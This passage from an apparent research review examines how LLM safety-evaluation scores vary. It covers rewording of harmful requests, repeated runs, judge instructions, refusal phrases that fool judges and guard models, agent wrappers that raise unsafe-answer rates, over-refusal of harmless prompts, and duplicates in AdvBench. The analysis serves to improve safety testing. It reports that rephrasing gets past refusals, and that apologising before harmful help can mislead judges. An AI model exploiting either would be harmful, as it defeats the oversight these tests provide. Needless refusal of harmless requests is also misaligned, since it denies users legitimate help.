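| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 58% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 55 of the 370 requests in the original wording. Another 48 got a safe answer in that wording but an unsafe one in at least one variant, so 103 requests, or 27.8%, got an unsafe answer in at least one wording. No variant had a higher rate of unsafe answers than the original, so a tester who looked only at the five percentages would have concluded that rewording made this model safer.

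Zhou and colleagues stress that the union exceeded the worst single wording in all five models, by 3.3 to 12.9 points, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. But the union can never be lower than the worst single wording, so the intervals could hardly have included zero, and the size of the gap is more informative than the fact that there is one.

### Whether extra tries explain the extra failures

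Testing a request in several wordings can find more failures simply because the model gets more tries. Even if wording had no effect, a model that sometimes gives unsafe answers at random would usually give more of them in five tries than in one.

Zhou and colleagues respond partly by comparing the observed union with the one that independent failures would produce:

U_independent = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

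For Gemini 2.5 Pro this is 1 − 0.851 × 0.857 × 0.922 × 0.935 × 0.927, or about 42%. The observed rate is much lower, at 27.8%, and the other four models show the same pattern, so the same requests evidently tend to fail in several wordings.

This comparison doesn't rule out chance, however. Suppose that 30 out of 100 requests each have a 50% chance of an unsafe answer on every try, whatever the wording, and that the other 70 are always safe. On a single try, about 15% of the requests get an unsafe answer. Over five tries, 30 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 29%, get at least one, while the independence formula predicts 56%. Random variation alone could produce figures very like Gemini 2.5 Pro's, as long as some requests are riskier than others.

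The repeat-run control is much better evidence. Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of all 370 requests five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, again at temperature 0. The text of the answers often changed (98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed), but no request went from safe to unsafe in either model. The 95% interval is 0% to 1.0%, well below the two models' new exposure across wordings of 9.2% and 6.2%. Random variation between runs therefore explains almost none of the extra failures in these models, although the judge may have mislabelled some of the responses to the variants.

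The control did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest new exposure, or the other two models. The extra failures in these three models may well come from wording too, but the study did not test this. The result also applies only to temperature 0, and higher temperatures add random variation.

### How far the result carries

The size of the union depends on which wordings the tester chooses. Three of the four variants in this study used the same Chinese translation tool, which probably made their failures overlap more than those of unrelated rewrites would. The indirect questions, which did not use the tool, added between 1.1 and 4.6 points of new exposure on their own in the three models with published figures. Faulty rewrites had a small effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's union, which fell from 27.8% to 25.9% when only variants judged to keep the meaning were counted. But one model judged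 both the meaning of the variants and the safety of the answers, so its mistakes could affect both.

More fundamentally, the 27.8% applies only to these five wordings, because nobody has defined the population of wordings from which they would be a sample. It is not an estimate of how many requests would fail in at least one possible wording, or of how many would fail in the wordings users choose.

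The same limit applies to the study's advice on how many wordings to test. On average, one wording picked at random from the five found 53% of the requests in the union, two found 73% and three found 85%. All five found 100% by definition, and a sixth could add more failures. Three wordings are a reasonable starting point for a small budget, but they aren't guaranteed to find 85% of all failures.

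All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released successors. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used five wordings of each of 115 dual-use requests, which have both a legitimate and a harmful reading. On average, a model's answers were safe in all five wordings for 53.2% of the requests, unsafe in all five for 21.4%, and mixed for 25.4%. Models are evidently still sensitive to wording. But dual-use requests are borderline, so the mixed share is probably higher than it would be for plainly harmful requests. Most of the models also ran at their provider's default temperature, so some of the mixed results may be random.

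The finding that no single variant was worst for every model may not hold generally either. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models and found that one grammatical form was the worst for all of them. With that form, the share of requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one of ten tries rose by 15 to 71 percentage points.

### High refusal rates can hide unstable requests

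When each request is tested in many variants, a model can have a refusal rate above 90% and still fail on a large share of the requests. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) started with about 65 requests for malicious material that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused. Heverin then gave the models 25 variants of each request and sorted the responses by hand into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance.

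| Model | Base requests | Responses | Refused | Base requests with at least one lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 1,625 | 95.6% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66 | 1,649 | 94.7% | 31.8% |

GPT-4o lapsed 71 times, all on the same 18 requests, and refused the other 47 in all 25 variants. If the lapses had fallen at random across the variants, about two-thirds of the requests would have had at least one. The subject of the request mattered more than the style of the rewrite. GPT-4.1's lapse rate, for instance, was 24.0% for text related to ransomware and zero for malware code.

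These figures need more caution than those of Zhou and colleagues. Some variants changed the scope of the request, for example by asking for a general description instead of the full material, so answering them may be less harmful than answering the original. Heverin also counted partial compliance as a lapse, including refusals that still gave some relevant information. There was no repeat-run control, so some lapses may have been random. Every base request had to be refused at the start, so the study doesn't cover requests that the models would have answered in their original form. It does show clearly that the lapse rate depends heavily on the unit of counting, since about 5% of responses were lapses but roughly 30% of requests had at least one.

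### Harmless requests in several wordings

Rewording can also make models refuse harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues repeated their procedure with the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and counted those that a model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one variant. The rate was 6% for both GPT-4o models, 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek-V3. The harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that rewording makes refusals less predictable for both kinds of request rather than simply weakening them.

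For *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built ParaGuard, a larger collection of about 10,000 prompts. They sampled 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two other over-refusal sets, generated five variants of each, and applied automatic checks for meaning, novelty and harmlessness.

They wanted to measure how consistently a model refuses separately from how often it refuses. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They then calculated a confusion index from how the refused prompt differed from the accepted ones in three respects: the model's numerical representations of the words, the probabilities it assigned to them, and perplexity, which measures how unlikely the whole text is according to the model. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.

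Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. This hundredfold gap exaggerates the difference in consistency. The average index was 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen3, a moderate difference that the rate magnified because the threshold of 0.75 lies just above Mistral's average. The results are also uncertain because a keyword search identified the refusals and the check on meaning required a similarity score of only 0.60, which is low enough to let through variants that mean something else.

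A simpler measure of consistency is the share of requests that a model refuses in some wordings but not in others. On the harmful requests of Zhou and colleagues, this share was between 15% and 18% for the two GPT models, 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone with the labels can calculate this share without access to the model's internal numbers.

### Reporting the average, the spread or the worst case

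A test with several wordings produces several scores, and the tester has to decide which to report. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average unsafe-answer rate over the five wordings is 10.2%, the spread (the highest per-wording rate minus the lowest) is 8.4 points, and the union rate is 27.8%. The original wording alone gives 14.9%, which is higher than the average but lower than the union rate. Whether testing only one wording makes the model look safer than it is therefore depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

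Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the purpose of an evaluation should determine how scores from different wordings are summarized. A developer whose product relies on one fixed instruction can find the best-performing wording and use it. Someone testing how well a model handles varied wording should look at the average score. The best score is rarely useful in refusal testing because users choose their own words.

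The average across wordings is useful for questions about ordinary use, such as how often a chatbot will give unsafe answers to people who don't try to get around its refusals. The wordings should then resemble what users write, and common phrasings should count for more than rare ones. An equally weighted average of a translation, a mixed-language version and three English versions doesn't represent any particular group of users.

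The spread, which Sclar and colleagues define as the gap between the best and worst scores over equivalent prompt formats, shows whether a ranking of models depends on the wording. They found a median spread of 7.5 points in accuracy across 53 tasks with models from 2023 or earlier. In the refusal data, GPT-4o-mini had a lower unsafe-answer rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original wording (7.6% against 14.9%), but a higher one in Chinese translation (13.5% against 7.8%).

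Individual answers can change even when the spread is small. In the ten-request example, the spread is zero even though the answers to three requests changed between safe and unsafe. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found a similar pattern in accuracy tests. They argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring rules that reject correct answers in an unexpected form. For Gemma 2 on a set of science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across 12 prompt templates fell from 28 points with a rigid rule to half a point with a language model as judge. Yet when people checked the answers to 300 questions from six tests, only 73% of the questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates.

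The worst case matters most for deliberate misuse, because a person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request. A report should say which of two worst cases it uses. The first is the result for the single wording with the worst result across the whole list, which is 14.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second uses the worst wording for each request separately. When every answer is either safe or unsafe, the second is the union rate, which is 27.8% for the same model.

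Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argue for choosing the worst wording of each request, though they studied helpfulness, not safety. They tested each query in its original wording and ten paraphrases, and measured how often a judge preferred a model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. Llama 2 70B won 32% of the comparisons with the original wording, 55% with the best wording for each query and 9% with the worst. The worst wording was rarely the same for different models, and neither the models' internal states nor the perplexity of a prompt predicted it well. A tester therefore can't find the worst wording on one model and reuse it for others.

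A worst-case figure can only rise as the tester adds wordings and tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 100 answers per prompt from three small open models, using 100 requests from StrongREJECT. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the most harmful rewrite of each. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 5% to 31%. These percentages are not comparable with a result that counts requests with any harmful answer across five wordings tried once each. Any worst-case result should therefore come with the number of wordings and tries per wording, and comparisons between models should use the same numbers for each.

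If testers publish the label for every request in every wording, they don't have to choose one summary. Readers can calculate the average, the spread or the union themselves and see which requests caused the failures.

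## Separating wording effects from random variation and scoring errors

A model can appear to refuse a request in one wording and help with it in another even when the wording has no effect. Some models answer the same text differently from one run to the next, and some judges label the same answer inconsistently.

### How often answers change between runs

A language model normally draws each token at random from the likely ones. The random seed, a number the tester can set, determines the sequence of draws. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs should in principle give identical text.

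In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 responses in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The flip rate below is the share of requests whose five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label.

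| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| **Mean** | **7.8%** | **13.9%** | **16.8%** | **19.4%** |

Many of these flips are between a refusal and a hedged answer rather than a fully helpful one. Across all 20 answers to each request, the flip rate averaged 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted hedged answers, labeled partial compliance, as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals. The flips were also concentrated in requests that are only arguably harmful. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. The unstable requests included 89.3% of the 112 about copyrighted text but only 22% of the 118 about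 hacking.

Larsen also estimated how reliable a single run is, using Llama 3.1 8B and a different judge. One run matched the majority label of all 20 runs for 92.5% of requests. When the majority was taken over five runs at the same temperature, the match was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures are slightly too high because the majority includes the run being tested. Using three runs instead of one raised the match at temperature 1.0 to 94.8%.

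Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a mismatch on 7.5% of requests shifts the overall refusal rate by less than 7.5 points. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated their tests of several small open models at temperature 0, and between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal labels changed. But in the nine tests with a published repeat, the refusal rate on harmful requests moved by at most two points. Run-to-run variation is therefore a bigger problem for measures built from individual labels, such as the union rate and new exposure, than for a simple average.

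### Why Zhou and colleagues saw no flips at temperature 0

Larsen's flip rates at temperature 0 seem to contradict Zhou and colleagues' repeat-run control, in which none of 370 requests went from safe to unsafe. The wording of the answers varied in both studies, so stable text does not explain why the control found no such changes. Larsen's five answers were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5. The answers probably varied because graphics processors round numbers differently when they handle requests in different batches.

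The studies differed in at least four other ways. Zhou and colleagues counted only changes from safe to unsafe, whereas Larsen counted any change among three labels. Zhou's team ran their judge at temperature 0, while Larsen left Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default of 1.0. The requests in Zhou's study covered physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violence, but not copyright. Zhou's team also tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 instead of small open models. Nobody has changed these one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each affected the results.

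The judge caused some of the label flips. Larsen looked at requests for which all five answers at temperature 0 were identical, so any difference in labels had to come from the judge. The labels differed for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 are therefore judge noise. If the judge was equally inconsistent on requests whose answers did vary, judge noise would account for about 50 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips, but only one or two of Llama's 45.

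The two results are compatible if repeated runs mostly move borderline answers back and forth and rarely turn a safe answer into harmful help. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) offers some support for this at a high sampling temperature. It took requests that a model had answered harmlessly, without refusing, at temperature 0 and sampled new answers to them at temperature 2. Only 0.72% to 1.40% of the new answers were harmful, depending on the model.

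### Variation from fine-tuning

Repeating a test on one model does not capture variation from training. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two general-purpose instruction datasets that contained no safety questions. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, then ran SORRY-Bench on every version.

Fine-tuning made the models fulfil more harmful requests in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through one dataset fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests between models that their developer would regard as the same. Some of this difference comes from sampling at temperature 0.7. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the test on the same model, the results generally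 varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

A developer who trains one model with a new safety method and one without it could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the method. Likewise, if one fine-tuned model is more sensitive to paraphrase than another, the cause may be the random seed rather than the training data. The evidence comes from small models, and larger ones may vary less.

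### Equivalent judge instructions, different scores

Most benchmarks use one judge with one set of instructions, and few report how their results would change with a different judge or different instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. They asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall verdict, and either gave the judge the role of an expert or did not. Each of the four combinations had three versions that differed only in phrasing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used all 12 to judge the same responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests.

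The harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions, a difference of 24.2 points (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7). Changing the phrasing while holding the structure and role constant moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. The other models were less affected, and GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. DeepSeek V3 ranked last for safety under every set of instructions, but the order of the middle-ranked models was unreliable. For example, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places in 84% of bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the requests.

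Much of this sensitivity comes from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the set. Their harmful-response rate moved by 39.6 points across the instructions, while no other topic's rate moved by more than 5.4. Averaged over the six models, the lowest and highest overall rates were about 5.7% and 17.6%, so copyright could account for roughly 10 of the 12 points between them. A tester who reports copyright separately, or leaves it out, would probably get a much more stable score. The copyright result fits Larsen's finding that these requests were the least stable between runs.

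Zhang's experiment shows that a harmful-response rate means little without the exact text of the judge's instructions. Two studies that used the same requests and the same judge model could differ by 20 points just because their instructions to the judge differed. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which instructions are right.

### When a refusal phrase misleads the judge

Some judges treat a refusal phrase as a sign that the whole response is safe, but models sometimes apologise and then help anyway. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 300 harmful responses from JailbreakBench. They added a refusal sentence to each response and left the harmful content unchanged, so a correct judge would keep its verdict.

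GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Random variation does not explain GPT-4o-mini's rate, since the model gave inconsistent verdicts on only 0.5% of the unmodified responses. Taking the majority of three verdicts lowered the rate only to 18.2%. Shorter instructions to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content lowered it to 1.7%, although the original instructions already included a warning that a refusal followed by operational detail is unsafe.

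The problem also affects guard models, which are classifiers trained to screen requests or responses for harm and sometimes used as judges in testing. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the training data. In WildGuardMix, a public training set for guards, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labelled "unharmful", so a guard can learn to treat refusal language as a sign of safety. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding refusal phrases to harmful responses. For 37.7% of the responses, at least one of three phrases made the guard trained on this set miss the harm, while unrelated sentences did so for only 0.7%. Two guards trained on more varied safe responses had rates of about 5% with refusal phrases, close to their rates with unrelated sentences.

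Scoring errors can look like wording effects. If a model helps equally often with a direct request and its paraphrase, but more often apologises before helping with the direct version, a judge that counts apologies as refusals will make the paraphrase appear more dangerous.

### When the harm label does not measure harm

The opposite failure is a judge that treats every response except a refusal as harmful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found one while auditing tests that present harmful requests in encoded text. As a check, they gave the judge unencoded exchanges in which four models had responded to 100 harmless requests. The judge marked 61% to 70% of these exchanges as harmful, depending on the model, and every such verdict had to be an error. On harmful requests, the share of responses it marked as harmful was within one percentage point of the share that were not refusals, for all four models.

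Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore reported no unsafe-answer rates. Their separate refusal judge was much better, and on plain text it clearly separated harmful from harmless requests. Its main fault was counting responses that only repeated the encoded text as refusals, as instructed. Some benchmarks include harmless requests to measure over-refusal. These requests are also an easy way to test a harm judge, because the correct verdict is usually known in advance.

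A plain refusal is generally easier to recognise than harm. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), judges from three model families each labelled the same 250 responses twice for explicit refusal, and all six labels agreed for 98% of the responses. *PowerBench* (2026) tests how models handle requests to shift power between groups. Its judge agreed with human annotators on 90% of the harm labels in a sample of 60 responses, but it marked none of the responses as harmful, while the annotators marked six. The judge detected refusals better, catching 93% of them, and correctly labelled 84% of the non-refusals.

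Agreement between judges is a poor measure of scoring quality when unsafe answers are rare. Two judges can agree on most responses and find similar totals, yet disagree about which answers are unsafe. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel 250 of the responses in their five-wording study, the two judges agreed on 95.2% and found 21 and 19 unsafe answers. These figures imply that both judges flagged only 14 of the 26 answers that at least one flagged. The choice of judge hardly affects the overall rate here, but it could change which requests count as newly exposed.

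### Refusal rate and unsafe-answer rate as separate outcomes

A model can stop refusing without starting to give harmful help. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to several GPT models, directly and through agent software for scientific research. Each system answered every request three times. A keyword search identified refusals, and three judges based on GPT-5.5 identified harmful answers. The table shows averages over the three runs for two models, alone and inside DrugAgent, software for drug discovery.

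| System | Refusal rate | Unsafe-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent | 18.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna alone | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent | 8.7% | 1.3% |

DrugAgent lowered the refusal rate of both models, but only GPT-5.2 gave many more unsafe answers. GPT-6-Luna refused fewer than half of the requests even without DrugAgent, and at least 51% of its responses were neither refusals nor unsafe answers. Someone who reported only GPT-6-Luna's refusal rate would conclude that DrugAgent had made it much less safe, even though its unsafe-answer rate showed no harm.

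The study does not establish what the remaining responses contained. They may have been safe alternatives, incomplete answers or failed attempts at harmful chemistry. Failed attempts are a weak form of safety, since a more capable model might succeed. The keyword search may also have missed unusually phrased refusals, which would make the refusal rates too low.

The measured rate of unsafe answers also depends on how the three runs are combined. GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent gave unsafe answers to 50% of the requests in an average run, but 72% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of the three runs. In another agent, ChemToolAgent, the average for GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 6.0% to 4.7%, while the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer stayed at 10%. A test that compares wordings has to use the same number of runs for each wording and combine them in the same way.

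### Correcting a score for judge errors

If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can estimate the true rate from the reported one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers. Applied to unsafe answers, sensitivity (q₁) is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags, and specificity (q₀) is the share of safe answers that it correctly passes. If the true unsafe-answer rate is θ, the expected reported rate is

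p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose that 3% of a model's answers are unsafe, and that the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Then

p = 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.027 + 0.0485 = 0.0755

The measured rate of unsafe answers is 7.55%, two and a half times the true rate, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged answers are actually safe. This happens because there are 32 times as many safe answers as unsafe ones, even though the judge is wrong about safe answers only half as often. With these error rates, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above.

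Solving the equation for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example this is (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.0255 / 0.85, which is exactly 3%.

The result is exact only because the example assumes that the error rates are known. In practice, testers have to estimate them from responses that people have also labelled. With n test responses, m₀ labelled safe responses and m₁ labelled unsafe ones, Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a variance that leads to this standard error:

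SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With 520 test responses and human labels for 100 safe and 100 unsafe responses, the standard error in the example is 2.8 points, almost as large as the 3% estimate. Raising the number of labelled safe responses to 1,000 reduces it to 1.6 points. More labelled unsafe responses would make almost no difference, because their term is multiplied by θ², or 0.0009. When unsafe responses are rare, most of the labelling effort should therefore go into measuring how often the judge flags safe ones.

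The correction also fails when the judge is poor. Its denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction can also mislead when testers estimate the judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. In a case study on exam questions, one judge's denominator for biology was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Reusing the error rates could even make the worse model appear better with high confidence.

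The same problem can arise when comparing wordings. Suppose that 3% of answers are unsafe both in English and in Chinese translation, but that the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe English answers and 8% of safe Chinese ones. The reported rates would be 7.55% and 10.46%. Correcting both with the English error rates gives 3% and 6.4%, so the correction makes a false wording effect larger. In Gringras's study of agent software, a keyword search would have produced false findings because its errors also depended on the kind of output. Repeating the original wording, as Zhou and colleagues did, cannot reveal this problem, because the repeats contain no Chinese answers. Testers need separate human labels for each wording, and also for each model if they want to compare models.

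### A design that separates the causes

To separate these causes, a tester can cross requests, wordings, runs and judges, so that every request appears in every wording, every wording gets several runs and every judge labels every response. With 300 requests, three wordings, three runs and two judges, this takes 2,700 responses and 5,400 labels for each model. The tester then changes one thing at a time:

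| What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| A second pass by the same judge | Response and instructions | Randomness in the judge |
| The judge or its instructions | Response | Dependence on the choice of judge |
| A person replaces the judge | Response | The judge's errors, estimated for each wording |
| The run | Request, wording and judge | Randomness in the model, plus randomness in the judge |
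| The wording | Request, judge and number of runs | The wording effect, plus any judge errors specific to a wording |
| The request | Wording and judge | How much the score depends on the choice of requests |

The second pass and the human labels need only a sample of the responses. If testers oversample flagged responses for human labeling, they have to weight them back to their real share before calculating sensitivity and specificity.

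For the wording effect, the useful comparison is between disagreement across wordings and disagreement within them. Suppose that a request gets the label "unsafe" with probability a in wording A and b in wording B. One run of each will get different labels with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two runs of A will differ with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs of B with probability 2b(1 − b). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

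excess disagreement = (a − b)²

If the model gives an unsafe answer half the time in both wordings, the labels will differ in half of all comparisons between wordings. Repeated runs of one wording will differ just as often, so the excess is zero. If the model gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time in one wording and 50% in the other, the labels still differ half the time across wordings but only 34% of the time, on average, within them, so the excess is 16 percentage points. Three runs give little information about a single request, so the tester should average the excess over all requests. The tester should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole requests with all their answers, since answers to the same request are not independent. The unsafe-answer rate for each wording shows which one is worse, because the excess measures only how much they differ.

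A simpler check works for the union rate, which is the share of requests that get at least one unsafe answer. The tester runs the original wording three times, runs each of three wordings once, and compares the two rates. The model gets three tries either way, so extra tries cannot explain a difference, though it may only mean that one of the new wordings draws more unsafe answers than the original.

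Sending the wordings in mixed order also helps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the changes between their repeated runs to how requests were grouped into batches, so a tester who sends all the paraphrases together could mistake a batch effect for a wording effect.

The full design requires many runs, and not every test needs it. At temperature 0, a tester can repeat a sample of the requests first and run the rest only once if almost no labels change. At higher temperatures, Larsen's results suggest at least three runs per request, and five or more where individual labels matter. To attribute a difference to a fine-tuning method, a tester also has to train several models with each method, using different seeds.

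## Checking the public prompts for duplicates and alarming words

Before paying for any model runs, a tester can check the prompts for near-duplicates and openly alarming wording. Near-duplicates make the usual margin of error too small, and alarming wording can make harmful requests easier to recognise than the ones people really send.

### How to find near-duplicates

A search for identical text misses prompts that differ by a word or two. To catch those, the tester uses an embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts that have similar meanings. The tester then calculates the cosine similarity of every pair (134,940 pairs for the 520 prompts of AdvBench) and treats pairs above a cut-off as near-duplicates.

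No single similarity cut-off for identifying duplicates suits every prompt set. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined 128,408 pairs of training texts and test questions and suggests a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.6. Fewer than 1% of the pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were true duplicates, and the share rose steadily above that. On AdvBench, where most prompts are short commands about crimes, a cut-off that low would merge nearly all the prompts. A tester can choose a cut-off for a particular set by reading a sample of pairs at each level of similarity and counting how many are requests for the same thing.

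The result also depends on the rule for grouping similar prompts. Suppose the cut-off is 0.9, and prompts A and C each have a similarity of 0.92 with prompt B but 0.83 with each other. If the tester links every pair above the cut-off, all three end up in one group. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, used a rule that goes through the list in order and drops any prompt too similar to one already kept. That rule would keep A and C if A came first, but only B if B came first.

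*EUDAIMONIA*'s developers removed exact copies, applied this rule at a cut-off of 0.85, and then read the remaining queries. During this reading, they cut one part of the benchmark from 368 queries to 322, partly because the automatic step had missed some near-duplicates.

### Duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, audited AdvBench and the 200 standard prompts of HarmBench in this way, using a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and similarity cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.99. They compared the results with random samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The sizes have to match because each prompt in a larger set has more chances to resemble another.

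At a similarity cut-off of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench prompts had at least one near-duplicate, compared with about 6% of the mathematics problems. The AdvBench figure was over 45% at 0.95 and over 11% at 0.99. When Golchin and Wetter merged near-duplicates at 0.9, only 207 of the 520 prompts remained.

HarmBench had much less duplication than AdvBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, 16% of its prompts had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% of the mathematics problems. At 0.9, Golchin and Wetter kept all 200 prompts. Duplication is mainly a problem with AdvBench, and with later sets to the extent that they borrowed from it.

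The comparison with GSM8K probably exaggerates the contrast. A school mathematics problem is usually a short story with its own names and quantities, while many AdvBench prompts are single commands that open the same way, which makes even requests for different things more similar. Golchin and Wetter chose their embedding model partly to limit this effect. They also consider GSM8K a lenient standard, since people don't expect much variety from school mathematics. A list of varied one-sentence requests would have been a fairer comparison.

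A reader can see the repetition in AdvBench without an embedding model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) counted 24 prompts, or 4.6% of the set, as slight variations of one question about making a bomb. They also reported that 24 prompts contain the word "bomb", so a few of the 24 may share only a topic.

### What duplicates do to the score

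If 5% of a model's answers are unsafe, the 95% margin of error is

with 520 independent prompts: 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 520) ≈ 1.9 points

with 207 independent prompts: 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 207) ≈ 3.0 points

The 3.0-point figure assumes that the tester weights each group of near-duplicates equally. The raw score over all 520 prompts can be less precise, because it counts every prompt in a large group separately. Suppose one of the 207 groups contains 40 near-copies and the model treats them all alike. That single request moves the raw score by 40/520, or 7.7 points, which is more than the 5% unsafe-answer rate itself. With equal weights, it moves the score by 1/207, or about 0.5 points.

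If near-copies always get the same label, the effective sample size of the raw score is

n_eff = (Σ m_k)² / Σ m_k²

where m_k is the number of prompts in group k. With one group of 40 and the other 480 prompts spread evenly over 206 groups, this comes to 520² / 2,718, or about 99, and the margin of error is about 4.3 points. So merging the duplicates makes the estimate more precise even though it shortens the list.

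In practice near-copies do not always get the same label, so the real loss of precision is smaller. Golchin and Wetter picked one prompt at random from each group, on the view that one response is enough to show how a model handles that request. The five-wording study by Zhou and colleagues suggests otherwise, since models often refused a request in one wording and not in another. A tester who has already run the full list can do better by averaging the labels within each group and then averaging the groups:

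adjusted rate = (1/K) × Σ_k (1/m_k) × Σᵢ u_ik

where K is the number of groups and u_ik is 1 if the answer to prompt i in group k is unsafe and 0 if it is not. This uses every answer, and disagreement within a group is a free, if rough, measure of sensitivity to wording.

### Small subsets chosen in different ways

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the common prompt sets are already small and that researchers often test on only part of one. They cite studies that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and say that researchers often explain poorly or not at all how they chose them.

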